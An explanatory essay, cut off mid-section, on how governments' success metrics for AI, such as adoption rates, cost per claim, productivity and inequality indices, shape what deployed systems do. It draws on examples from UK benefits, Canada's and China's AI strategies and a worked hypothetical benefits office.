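# How a government's choice of success metric for AI shapes what AI delivers

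## What is a success metric for government AI, and how does it reach a deployed system?

A success metric is the quantity by which a government judges whether its use or promotion of artificial intelligence has worked. It may be the share of firms that use AI, the money a ministry saves, the number of claims an office decides in a week, or how satisfied people are with their lives. Someone usually chooses it early on, and that choice shapes what officials fund, what suppliers build and what the software computes.

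Governments promote AI in the economy, as investors and regulators, and also build or buy it for their own offices. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, discussion focuses on investment and regulation, although thousands of government AI projects are under way. A ministry that wants more firms to use AI can offer grants, tax relief, training or lighter rules, but the firms' managers decide whether to adopt it. A ministry that runs its own AI writes the contract, sets staff targets and can specify the number the software predicts. A bad metric for promoting AI may therefore waste money on unused licences, but one used inside a public office can determine whether a particular person gets paid.

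### Metrics, targets and proxies

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays a benefit to the families of disabled children and publishes the percentage of new claims it clears within 45 working days. DWP's *Disability Living Allowance for children timeliness performance* shows that percentage rising from 4.7% in August 2025 to 90.7% in March 2026. The percentage is a metric. If a minister promises 95% by next spring, 95% is a target, meaning a level of the metric to reach by a date, usually with reward or blame attached. The percentage is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal, presumably that families get the right money without a long wait.

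The stand-in doesn't measure whether decisions were right, and it covers only claims that staff have finished. In August they cleared 27,900 claims, just 1,300 of them in time, so most of that month's work must have been old cases. An office that set its old cases aside and handled only new ones would have reported a far better figure. The monthly totals (32,200 in September, 15,900 by December) look more like those of an office working through a backlog than one hiding it, but the definition would allow either.

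British officials have standard terms for the steps from spending to results. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) separates inputs (resources committed), outputs (what an office delivers), outcomes (early or medium-term results) and impacts (long-term results). For the disability claims, staff hours and software licences are inputs, decided claims are outputs, and a family that can now afford a carer is an outcome. From here on, "outcome" also covers long-term results. One solid argument for measuring outputs is that an office controls them, so it is much fairer to blame the office for slow decisions than for a child's health.

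### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

The best-known warning about targets comes from monetary policy. In the late 1960s economists found what looked like a stable relationship between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates, and in September 1971 the Bank of England began trying to control the growth of money by moving interest rates. Over the next two years a broad measure of money grew by about 26% a year and a narrow one by about 10%. The Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978) traces part of the gap to banks competing hard for large deposits, and to companies that borrowed on their credit lines in order to lend the money on at a profit. The total swelled for reasons that had little to do with spending in the shops. (The Bank had also lifted its old limits on lending in 1971, so the episode is no clean test.)

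Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control something. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Goodhart had noticed that the relationships seemed to break down worst for the measures of money that countries had picked as targets. But *Goodhart's law* (Goodhart, 2025) calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and it is best read as a tendency. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales may predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

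How quickly a measure stops tracking its intended goal depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard people, firms or software push to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on how agents reason and act, argues that a proxy can look sound under weak pressure and fail only when strong pressure moves things outside the range where the old correlation held. A metric that worked well in a six-month pilot, when nobody's budget depended on it, has therefore not been tested under the conditions of a national roll-out.

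The pressure acts in two ways, the first of which is through people, who respond to incentives. A manager whose budget depends on a number will find ways to raise it, some useful and some not. People also know what the number was for, so they can game it or quietly protect its purpose.

The other way a success metric reaches a deployed system is through the target variable, the quantity a machine-learning model is trained to predict. Developers collect past cases, each labeled with the answer, and adjust the model until its predictions match the labels. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff. No database records who is good, so the employer uses predicted sales figures instead. The model then ranks applicants by those figures, without access to anything else the employer meant by "good". Testing may not reveal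 the difference between the target and the goal. When police arrests are used to measure crime, the test cases have the same skewed labels as the training cases, so a model that reproduces the skew is rated highly accurate.

### The route from strategy to screen

Between a minister's speech and a caseworker's screen, several groups of people translate the metric into their own terms.

Ministers and their advisers start with broad aims. The OECD lists productivity, responsiveness and accountability as aims for AI in government. The UK's evaluation handbook, HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), places the choice of metrics at the stage where officials set objectives and ask what success would look like. Responsiveness and accountability have no obvious units of measurement, as productivity does, and an aim without a number can be dropped at this stage.

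The finance ministry then turns aims into savings targets. At the 2025 Spending Review, the British government told every department to find at least 5% in "savings and efficiencies" by 2028–29. The IFS, a research institute that studies public finances, calculates that this includes almost £14 billion from the delivery of public services. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that the efficiency part ranges from 0.8% of day-to-day spending in the education department to 13.1% in the tax authority. AI is meant to supply a good share of these efficiencies, according to City AM's *Spending Review*, which also quotes the IFS's outgoing director doubting that any serious department-by-department analysis lay behind the accompanying cuts to administration budgets.

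HM Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) defines a technical efficiency as more output for the same input, or the same output for less input, and distinguishes this from stopping activities. But that distinction depends on how precisely the output is defined. The National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that DWP, short of work coaches, has reduced its support for people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. If the output is the number of claimants seen, a ten-minute meeting counts as much as a half-hour one.

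Procurement officials and suppliers make the next translation, in the tender and the contract. They need a quantity that the supplier can influence and a contract manager can check, such as the number of claims processed. A family's wellbeing hardly qualifies. New Zealand is trying to ensure that outcomes are still considered at this stage. Under the Social Investment Agency's *Impact Measurement Standards*, anyone proposing a new social programme should describe how its inputs, activities and outputs will lead to the expected outcomes. The agency is working to build the standard into funding and commissioning.

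Next, government analysts design an evaluation, and outside specialists often carry it out. The *Magenta Book* distinguishes evaluation from "benefits management", the routine tracking of promised gains, which does not establish what caused a gain. An office that only tracks gains can credit its AI with a fall in costs that would have happened anyway.

Even a proper trial depends on what evaluators can count. The AI evaluation guidance gives a hypothetical example in which grant officers use AI to spot fraudulent applications. Officers with the tool reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of the same number, a difference of 1,000 rejections. Nobody can directly observe whether a rejection was correct, so the evaluators look at appeals. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the evaluators conclude that officers with the tool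 are not turning away more legitimate applications. But the same share of twice as many rejections is twice as many wrongful ones. If applicants overturn 4% of rejections in each group, that makes 40 wrongful rejections without the tool and 80 with it. These figures also leave out applicants who were wrongly rejected and never appealed.

Data scientists on the development team turn the goal into a prediction task, which is the most consequential step and the least visible. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) lists three decisions involved: what to predict, from which inputs, and for which population. Even a target that sounds simple, such as loan default, must be defined, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that lenders must first decide how many months of missed payments count. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a company's data science team and found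 that such choices were always negotiated, but rarely with explicit attention to their ethics. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), the labels in deployed tools are often imperfect proxies for the outcomes that human experts care about.

The team, or its client, also sets a decision threshold, the score above which a case triggers some action. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another, so setting it requires a judgement about which kind matters more, even though it looks like a technical setting to anyone outside the team.

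The staff who use the system are the last step. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months in an American child-welfare agency that used four algorithms daily, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They found that relying heavily on algorithms to serve bureaucratic processes could damage caseworkers' judgement, and that staff would support a tool only if they trusted the outcome it aimed at. Caseworkers can restore some of what was lost in earlier translations if their own targets leave them time.

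### One benefits office, two metrics

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. In 8,000 simple claims, the papers are in order and each decision costs £20 in staff time. The other 2,000 are complicated (by a missing document, an income that changes weekly, or a claimant who cannot manage the form) and cost £120 each because a caseworker has to gather the facts. Four in five claimants in each group are eligible, or 8,000 people in total. The office decides the simple claims on time and the complicated ones late. It then buys an AI tool to sort its claims.

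Suppose first that the government judges the office by cost per claim. In the tender, managers ask for less staff time per decided claim. The supplier trains the model on old case files, with staff minutes as the label. The data cost almost nothing because the office's systems already hold these records. The team sets the threshold at 45 minutes, and anyone whose claim is predicted to take longer gets an automatic letter saying the claim will close unless they send the missing evidence within 14 days. Half of them send it in time, and the office refuses the rest. A complicated claim now costs £30 on average.

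Now suppose the government judges the same office by whether it pays eligible people on time. Past refusals may have been wrong, so the office has to pay experienced caseworkers to re-examine a sample of old case files and record who was eligible and when, if ever, the money arrived. The model predicts which eligible claimants will miss the deadline without help. The team keeps the threshold for flagging claims low, because a needless phone call costs little and a missed claimant may lose a month's rent. For comparison, suppose the model flags the same 2,000 claims as before. This time a caseworker rings each claimant in the first week, at the same cost of £120 a claim, and 95% of the eligible claimants get their money on time.

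| | Before the tool | Under "cost per claim" | Under "eligible people paid on time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's target variable | none | staff minutes | eligible claimant misses the deadline |
| What a flagged claimant gets | – | a letter with a deadline | a phone call |
| Cost per claim, excluding the tool and its data | £40 | £22 | £40 |
| Eligible people paid on time | 6,400 (80%) | 7,200 (90%) | 7,920 (99%) |
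| Eligible people paid late | 1,600 | 0 | 80 |
| Eligible people refused | 0 | 800 | 0 |

Under the cost metric, the office does better than the old system on both headline figures and frees £180,000 a month for other uses. Spending that money on phone calls instead would get 720 more eligible people paid on time, at a cost of £250 per person. A finance minister could reasonably ask whether that is the best use of the money. But under the cost metric nobody has a reason to ask, because the office's accounts show the 800 eligible people it refused only as cheap decisions.

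The other metric also has a weakness. No office keeps a list of everyone who is eligible, so it has to estimate the number. An easy shortcut is to divide by the number of people whose claims it approved, which gives the office that sent letters a score of 100% (7,200 out of 7,200) and the office that made phone calls 99%.

The National Audit Office estimates "unfulfilled eligibility", roughly the money that claimants could have had but did not get, at £3.7 billion, with the highest rates among disability benefits. A separate statistic, which the minister Sherlock (2026) gave Parliament in *Social Security Benefits*, shows that 93% of Universal Credit claimants received their payment on time in October 2025. DWP does not break that figure down by claimants' characteristics or by whether they applied online, by telephone or through a home visit, so it does not show whether people with learning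 disabilities wait longer than everyone else.

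## Which metrics have governments chosen for AI?

Some early national AI strategies had few numbers to judge them by. After Germany adopted its first strategy in November 2018, critics complained that it lacked clear, measurable objectives. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, in *Benchmarking National AI Strategies*, considered this lack typical of German digital policy. Recent strategies have plenty of numbers, and the most prominent is often an adoption rate, the share of firms, people or agencies that report using AI. Canada and China have set two of the boldest adoption targets.

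### Canada: 60% of businesses by 2034

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which ministers launched in June under the title "AI for All", has three headline numbers. The Canadian government wants to raise business adoption of AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031. It also hopes to support a 3% rise in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion, but gives no date for this. The Prime Minister described the strategy more firmly at the launch, saying it "targets" an additional C$200 billion and 250,000 new jobs over the next five years.

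The growth figure would be hard to check. Canada's economy produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, so 3% of it is about C$100 billion. The larger sum may be a total over several years, but the government doesn't explain it. The government also expects AI to raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". At those rates, productivity would rise by 3% in about three to ten years even if the strategy did nothing. The jobs figure is "up to 250,000" on one page and "over 250,000" on another, and neither figure is net of the jobs that AI removes. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reports that officials plan to monitor displacement as well as job creation.

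The adoption rate is more reliable because an official statistics agency measures it. Statistics Canada asks a random sample of businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. The strategy's 12% comes from the spring 2025 survey. The agency had already finished its 2026 survey when the strategy launched. About a week later, its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put the rate at 19.2%, three times the 2024 figure.

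Getting from there to 60% by 2034 requires a rise of about five percentage points a year, and the rate has just risen by seven. Canada could therefore hit its target even if growth in adoption slowed, whatever the strategy's own programmes achieved. Progress may be hardest near the end, because 40% of businesses told the agency that AI is not relevant to them. If none of them changes its mind, all the remaining businesses would have to adopt AI to reach 60%.

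Elsewhere in the strategy, the government states the goal more loosely, saying that 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools" by 2034. How close Canada is to this goal depends on what counts as adoption. By the measure the government uses for international comparisons, only about 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized firms have adopted AI, against 18% in France and 26% in Germany. Yet nearly half of the owners of such firms have experimented with generative AI, and counting those experiments as adoption would put Canada most of the way to its target.

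None of the government's goals for fairness or wellbeing sets both a target level and a deadline. The government wants AI to "secure our wellbeing", and it promises to address the barriers that racialized communities and people with disabilities face. It defines shared prosperity as productivity gains that "flow into paychecks, not just profits". Statisticians could test for shared prosperity fairly easily by comparing growth in median pay with growth in output per hour, but ministers have set no target level for it.

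Two goals come closer. AI systems inside the federal government must "perform equally well in both official languages", which anyone with a good set of test questions in English and French could check. The first of several planned "AI missions" commits C$200 million to better health outcomes. So far the government has put a number only on the funding, though it says its missions will have measurable targets. Its own strategy includes a model for such targets. At St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, a system called CHARTWatch warns nurses and doctors hours before a patient's condition is likely to worsen, and unexpected deaths on the ward dropped by 26% after the hospital turned it on.

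### China: over 70% by 2027

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" policy, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The policy calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent" economy and society, with no numerical target.

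The State Council did not specify what its AI penetration rate is a share of. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, a newsletter analysis, takes the target to mean more than 70% of people in China. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, takes it to mean adoption across the policy's six priority areas, which run from science and industry to governance and global cooperation. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the summary on the government's English website, repeats the percentages without a definition. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, noted soon after the launch that there was no guidance on measurement.

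China's progress looks very different under each reading of the target. In December 2025 the country had 602 million users of generative AI, or 42.8% of the population, according to People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026). That share had risen by 25 percentage points in a year, and the same rise again would bring it to 68%. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) puts the figure for larger manufacturers at just over 30%, in a passage about AI's spread through factories. The target is therefore a long way off if it is about industry, but if it is about devices, the rate will rise as people replace their old phones.

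Regulators have begun to settle some of the definitions. Companies started selling "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" in 2023 and used the label loosely because there was no agreed standard, according to a government-linked think tank cited in Huanqiu's report on new guidance for AI measurement (2026). The industry ministry and other agencies have since launched a set of national standards, GB/Z 177–2026, that defines intelligent devices and sets out grades of intelligence and test methods, the trade newspaper China Electronics News reports. Such standards establish what counts as an AI phone, but calculating a penetration rate also requires a denominator, and no official formula appears to have been published.

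The people who wrote the target may not mind that it is vague. Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that China's leadership often uses technology plans to announce a priority. Local officials then do something, almost anything, to advance it, because they can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Companies and investors follow the subsidies. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also treats the percentages as signals about where officials and firms should put their effort, and suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a more informative measure.

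Officials have responded to the national target. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the provinces' new five-year plans. In December 2025, Chongqing's municipal "AI Plus" action plan (2025) promised to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the country, and 80% by 2027. It uses the national phrase about devices and agents, so the city is competing on a number that nobody has publicly defined.

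How the party assesses these officials is only partly clear. It has a formal system for carbon emissions, with five main indicators and nine supporting ones, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. A province that misses one main indicator or three supporting ones must propose corrective action within 30 days, and the annual results go into senior officials' performance reviews. No comparable rule for AI penetration has surfaced. *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion, testing local governance* (Chen, 2026) describes the 2026 changes to the appraisal system as vague. A party campaign that year also warned officials against pursuing industries such as AI without regard to local conditions. One expert in the South China Morning Post's *Why is the Communist Party of China warning cadres about their performance?* (2026) expects the campaign to count in promotions.

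The party has reason to worry. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or anyone needed them, according to the consultant Kendra Schaefer in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Officials seeking promotion can pursue a metric aggressively even when nobody has defined it, and a building is easier to show to a superior than a factory that runs a little better.

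### Seven other governments

South Korea's goals are the closest match to these two adoption targets. In September 2024 its government said it wanted 70% of industry and 95% of the public sector to use AI by 2030. The European Union's Digital Decade programme, which dates from 2022, calls for at least 75% of enterprises to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A company that keeps its accounts in the cloud but has never used AI therefore counts towards the EU target.

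Other governments mostly measure inputs. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 included a target to expand the state's AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, separate from the savings target for departments. The IndiaAI Mission of March 2024 has a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (well over a billion US dollars) and includes a plan for at least 10,000 AI chips. Singapore's target, set in its December 2023 strategy, is 15,000 AI practitioners.

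New Zealand's July 2025 strategy includes an estimate that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038. This is a forecast, not a target the government has to meet. The United States' AI Action Plan, published the same month, set no target rate for national adoption, although federal agencies publish an inventory of their own AI uses. The American aim, which DigiChina quotes for comparison with China's, is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

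The table goes by the documents named in it. Governments may have added numbers since.

| Government and document | Main goals with a number | Equity, inclusion, solidarity and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, AI for All (2026) | 60% of businesses by 2034; up to 250,000 jobs by 2031; 3% of GDP, no date | In words, plus equal performance in English and French |
| China, AI Plus (2025) | Over 70% penetration by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | In words: shared benefits, "a warmer smart society" |
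| South Korea, national strategy directions (2024) | 70% of industry and 95% of the public sector by 2030 | In words |
| European Union, Digital Decade (2022) | 75% of enterprises using cloud, big data or AI by 2030 | 80% of adults with basic digital skills by 2030 |
| United Kingdom, AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | 20 times the public AI computing capacity by 2030 | In words |
| India, IndiaAI Mission (2024) | ₹10,372 crore over five years; at least 10,000 AI chips | In words |
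| Singapore, National AI Strategy 2.0 (2023) | 15,000 AI practitioners | In words: AI for the public good |
| New Zealand, AI strategy (2025) | None; a forecast of NZ$76 billion by 2038 | In words |
| United States, AI Action Plan (2025) | None | In words: "human flourishing" |

The one clear exception in the last column is the EU's goal for digital skills, which isn't specific to AI. The EU could also meet it while a fifth of adults still lacked those skills, and they are probably the people an inclusion policy most needs to reach.

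Governments rarely mention solidarity by name. The Canadian strategy treats it as sharing the gains. The State Council comes closer to solidarity in the sense of strong social ties. It gives AI a role in "weaving interpersonal relationships" and in providing comfort, companionship and care for the elderly, but sets no target for any of these. Greater use of companion apps would count towards the penetration rate whether their users saw more or less of their neighbours.

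Governments know about these risks. *Strategising AI at the National Level*, an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, lists job insecurity and a widening digital divide among the concerns about AI. Governments could survey both quite easily.

### Research on strategy indicators

*Indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a method for finding gaps in what a strategy measures. It starts from 56 indicators, draws on 13 countries, and arrives at 30 indicators that are feasible to collect. The user then matches these to the actions planned in a strategy, and any action without a matching indicator is a possible gap. The paper applies the method to Brazil's strategy. It also finds that few countries' strategies set performance indicators.

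Canada's AI strategy puts C$1 billion into helping businesses adopt AI, half as financing from a state-owned development bank and half through regional agencies. The matching metric for both halves is the adoption rate, and the metric for the training plans is a count of students and teachers. The promise to address barriers for people with disabilities has no matching metric, although Canada has published a standard for accessible AI that an auditor could check systems against.

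One weakness of the method is that it keeps only feasible indicators, which favours data that statistical offices already collect. If no agency has ever surveyed solidarity, nobody can report progress on it next year, so it would tend to drop out, and the remaining list would still look complete.

*AI metrics and policymaking* (Sioumalas-Christodoulou and Tympas, 2025) compared national AI strategies with global AI metrics, using manual content analysis and topic modelling, which finds themes by looking for words that tend to occur together. It found that the global metrics also concentrate on technology and economics, while the strategies emphasise wider social and ethical priorities. It concluded that the metrics need recalibrating.

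That conclusion may be too favourable to the strategies. Topic modelling measures how much of a document is about ethics or inclusion, but a government can write at length about inclusion without committing itself to anything. In Canada's case, the same document describes trust as "the north star" but sets its numerical target for adoption. Trust would have been just as easy to measure. The government cites a survey that ranks Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems, and it could have promised to reach the top half by 2034.

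### The dispute over adoption targets

A professor of health sciences at the University of Ottawa soon criticized the Canadian target directly. In *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates*, Deonandan (2026) argues that adoption is an input, which shows that somebody bought and installed a product but not whether it worked. A hospital that uses an AI triage tool counts as having adopted AI, and so does one that bought the tool, found that it did badly on its own patients and quietly stopped using it.

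Whether a firm that gave up on its AI tool counts as an adopter depends on the definition. If the target is for 60% of organisations to "have adopted" AI, the firm counts. Statistics Canada asks about the past 12 months, so the firm would leave its figures a year later. Those figures would still include firms that use AI badly alongside firms that use it well, without distinguishing between them.

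An AI licence is an input to the firm that buys it, but for a government that promotes AI, the firm's decision to adopt is an early outcome. The adoption rate is therefore a fair measure of whether a subsidy changed firms' behaviour, though a poor one of whether the change did any good.

The Government of Canada argues that "adoption will drive AI's benefits for Canadians", because people cannot gain from a tool they don't use. It adds that these benefits are not automatic and depend on people who understand the technology. The timing of the available data also supports the government's argument. Statistics Canada has comparable adoption figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026, but its new data on the benefits and challenges of AI for businesses will only start to appear in 2027. If ministers waited for a reliable productivity figure, they would have no metric to guide them in the first years of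 the strategy.

Both sides can use the history of computers. Deonandan recalls that firms invested heavily in information technology in the 1980s and 1990s while measured productivity growth stayed flat. The gains came late and unevenly, sometimes after a decade of reorganising how people worked. A government judging computers in 1990 would have considered them a failure by productivity and a success by sales. Neither measure would have shown that work still needed to be reorganised. Statistics Canada already has a rough measure of such reorganisation for AI. It found that 44.4% of businesses that use AI have changed their training or staffing practices because of it. Progress towards a target for that share could still be measured early, and the target would be harder to meet by buying licences.

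"No gains without adoption" is true, but it doesn't get the government to 60%. The rate counts firms, and small and medium-sized ones make up 99% of Canadian businesses. If every large company in the country adopted AI tomorrow, the rate would rise by one percentage point at most, though the effect on output could be considerable. Equally, Canada could reach 60% through small firms that use a chatbot to answer emails. Someone who wanted the C$200 billion would worry a great deal about how deeply the biggest employers use AI, which the headline target barely registers. (Someone who wanted small firms to keep up with large ones might prefer the target as it stands, and the government does say that it is aimed particularly at them.)

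Much of the disagreement is about why firms hold back. Among those that haven't adopted AI, 78% say they don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The government calls this a "translation problem" and thinks firms are waiting for practical tools for their own line of work. Some surely are, but others may be right that AI wouldn't benefit their business, in which case subsidising a licence wastes money while still raising the adoption rate. The survey answer can't distinguish the two groups, but a trial could do so by offering support to some firms and tracking their sales and costs.

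Deonandan's next objection is that a national rate can hide regional gaps. Canada could meet the 60% target with large gains for a few big firms in two or three cities, while rural regions and low-paid workers bear the disruption. The Statistics Canada survey gives this some support. In 2026, 21.0% of urban businesses used AI, compared with 9.9% of rural ones. Both shares had tripled in two years, so the ratio between them stayed the same, but the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to 11. By industry, the rate ranged from 42.3% in information and culture to 4.5% in farming, forestry and fishing, although agriculture is one of the strategy's five priority sectors. Because these figures are already public, the government could easily set a separate target for rural firms, which would answer most of this objection. That target still wouldn't show who gained, because a diagnostic tool that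 works well in downtown Toronto and badly in northern communities, to take Deonandan's example, counts as adopted in both places.

The last criticism is that a target changes what people report. Firms announce deployments, vendors sell licences that satisfy a procurement checkbox, and nobody has much reason to report a failed pilot, especially the minister who set the target. This criticism seems weaker for Canada's national figure than for the programmes underneath it. Firms gain nothing by exaggerating to Statistics Canada, whose 2026 results rest on 9,251 responses, but a firm that has taken public money to install AI has a strong incentive to tell the agency that paid that the installation went well. The risk of misreporting is greater still in China, where the officials who push for adoption stand to be promoted for it.

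As a remedy, Deonandan proposes a Canadian AI Outcomes Observatory, at arm's length from the departments that spend the money. Every federally funded AI project would have to state in advance which outcome it expected to change and how it would measure the change. The observatory would publish the results on a fixed schedule, favourable or not, and break them down by region, sector and type of worker. It would also keep a public register of successes and failures. At present, a vendor whose product has failed in one province can sell it unchanged in the next, and the register would let the second buyer find out about the failure.

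Deonandan expects critics to say this adds bureaucracy to innovation, and answers that ignorance is what really slows innovation, since governments keep funding the same disconnected pilots every year. That argument is persuasive for a C$200 million health mission, but less so for a grant that helps a bakery buy forecasting software, where the paperwork could cost more than the answer is worth. The observatory would probably need a minimum project size. It would also need some say over which outcomes departments choose, because an official who must name a measure in advance, and knows the result will be public, has good reason to pick one that will improve anyway.

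## What do productivity, equity, solidarity and wellbeing each count?

An official who has to name an outcome in advance needs to know what each option measures. Productivity has the most settled definition. Equity, solidarity and wellbeing can each be defined in several ways, and an AI project that does well by one definition may score nothing by another.

### Productivity

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for weighing up spending proposals, defines labour productivity as economic output over a period divided by the hours people worked. For a factory, statisticians take the value of what it made, remove the effect of price rises and divide by hours worked, which they get from surveys.

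A benefits office sells nothing, so statisticians often value its output at what it cost to produce. Suppose an office spends £10 million on 250,000 hours of staff time to decide 400,000 claims. With an AI tool, it decides the same number of claims in 200,000 hours for £8 million. Its output, valued at cost, and its hours have both fallen by a fifth, so output per hour is still £40. Yet staff now decide 2 claims an hour instead of 1.6, a gain of 25%.

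A direct count of claims solves that problem but, like DWP's timeliness figure, doesn't show whether the decisions were right. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect AI to improve public services mainly by making them more effective, not by increasing their volume. If they are right, official figures produced by either method could miss much of the benefit.

Official statistics also miss some AI use in the private economy. In May 2025, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription. National accounts don't explicitly record what the other users consumed, because no money changed hands. Firms also get AI inside software they already buy, so it seldom appears in the statistics as a separate purchase. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the steam engine, when tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more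 cotton but not the arrival of the factory.

Output can fall while people become better off. If a chatbot correctly tells a worried parent that a rash is harmless, the parent doesn't pay for an appointment, so GDP is lower even though the parent got the same answer sooner. Coyle and Poquiz suggest measuring time directly, through surveys of how people spend their working day and records of how long a service takes.

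Productivity is still a reasonable aim. Growth in output per hour is the main way living standards rise, and it can pay for better services. But the productivity figure doesn't measure who receives the gains. The Green Book lists several groups that may receive them, including workers through higher wages, customers through lower prices and shareholders through profits.

### Equity

The most common measure of income inequality is the Gini coefficient. It compares every person's income with everyone else's:

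G = (sum of all the gaps between incomes, counting each pair twice) ÷ (2 × n² × average income)

Here n is the number of people. For four people with incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000, the gaps add up to £200,000 and the denominator is 2 × 16 × £25,000, or £800,000, so the Gini is 0.25. The Gini would be 0 if everyone had the same income, and almost 1 if one person in a large country had all the income. The data come from household surveys and tax records.

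The Gini stays at 0.25 if the richest and the poorest of the four swap places, or if all four incomes double. It therefore can't show who lost a job to automation, or whether the poorest can afford more than before.

Equity can be measured as the gap in outcomes between groups, which shows who gains. If an office pays 85% of disabled claimants on time and 95% of other claimants, the gap is ten percentage points. The office could close the gap by paying fewer of the other claimants on time, so it needs to report both rates alongside the gap.

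Distributional weights answer a different question, which is how much a gain is worth given the income of the person who receives it. An extra £100 means more to a poor household than to a rich one, so the Green Book lets analysts multiply each group's gain by a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

A group's weight is the national median income divided by the group's income, raised to the power of 1.3, with both incomes adjusted for household size. For a group on half the median, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so £100 counts as £246. For a group on twice the median, £100 counts as £41. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, from a review of international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. With an exponent of 1, the poorer group's £100 would count as £200, and with 1.5 it would count as £283. Officials must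 also show the unweighted figures, so a minister can see how much of the result comes from the weights. Because the weights apply to whole groups, a poor person in a well-off group gets that group's low weight.

### A single index for income and inequality

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes one number that governments could watch as automation spreads, the Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index:

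GAGI = [(1 − G) × GDP per head ÷ consumer price index] ÷ [the same quantity in 2010]

A GAGI above 1 should mean that prosperity, adjusted for inequality and prices, has improved since 2010. Adjusting income for inequality is an old idea, as Kandasamy acknowledges, but this version is attractive because anyone can calculate it from public data. America's Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418 over the period, which lowers its GAGI by 3%, the same effect as a 3% fall in GDP per head.

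In all G7 economies, GAGI has stayed below ordinary GDP per head, and the gap has widened since 2022. Kandasamy notes that this coincides with the growth of generative AI but does not claim that AI caused it. A more likely explanation for most of the gap is that the formula adjusts for inflation twice, because it divides by consumer prices when its GDP figures are already in constant 2015 dollars.

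Kandasamy defends dividing by the consumer price index on the grounds that households buy different things from those the economy produces. That is true, but the right correction is to divide by the ratio of consumer prices to output prices. If every price and every income rises by 25%, nobody is better or worse off, but dividing by the whole consumer price index makes GAGI fall from 1 to 0.80.

American consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which would lower GAGI by about 20%, compared with 3% for the change in the Gini since 2010. Kandasamy suggests recalculating the index with a single price adjustment but hasn't yet done so. Until someone does, a government that used GAGI to warn of AI's effects would mostly be measuring inflation.

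### Solidarity

In writing about AI, solidarity often means sharing, as it does in Canada's strategy. *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* (Luengo-Oroz, 2019) defines it as "the equal and just sharing of prosperity and burdens", and notes that only 6 of 84 sets of AI principles mention it. Its proposals include a tax on automation and a royalty for people whose data train a model, so that doctors who taught an AI to diagnose a disease would earn something each time a hospital used it. Luengo-Oroz also wants developers to assess long-term harms, such as carbon emissions, before they deploy a system.

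This principle has no agreed formula. A government could track the share of national income that goes to wages, or the royalties it has paid out, but it would have to decide what a just share was.

The economists Katharina Lima de Miranda and Dennis Snower use the word for something else, the strength of people's ties and their willingness to help each other. Their index is one of four on a dashboard called SAGE, which stands for solidarity, agency (people's power to shape their own prospects), gain (GDP per head) and environment. The original version, which the Global Solutions Initiative's *Recoupling Dashboard* publishes for 35 countries from 2007 to 2018, has three components:

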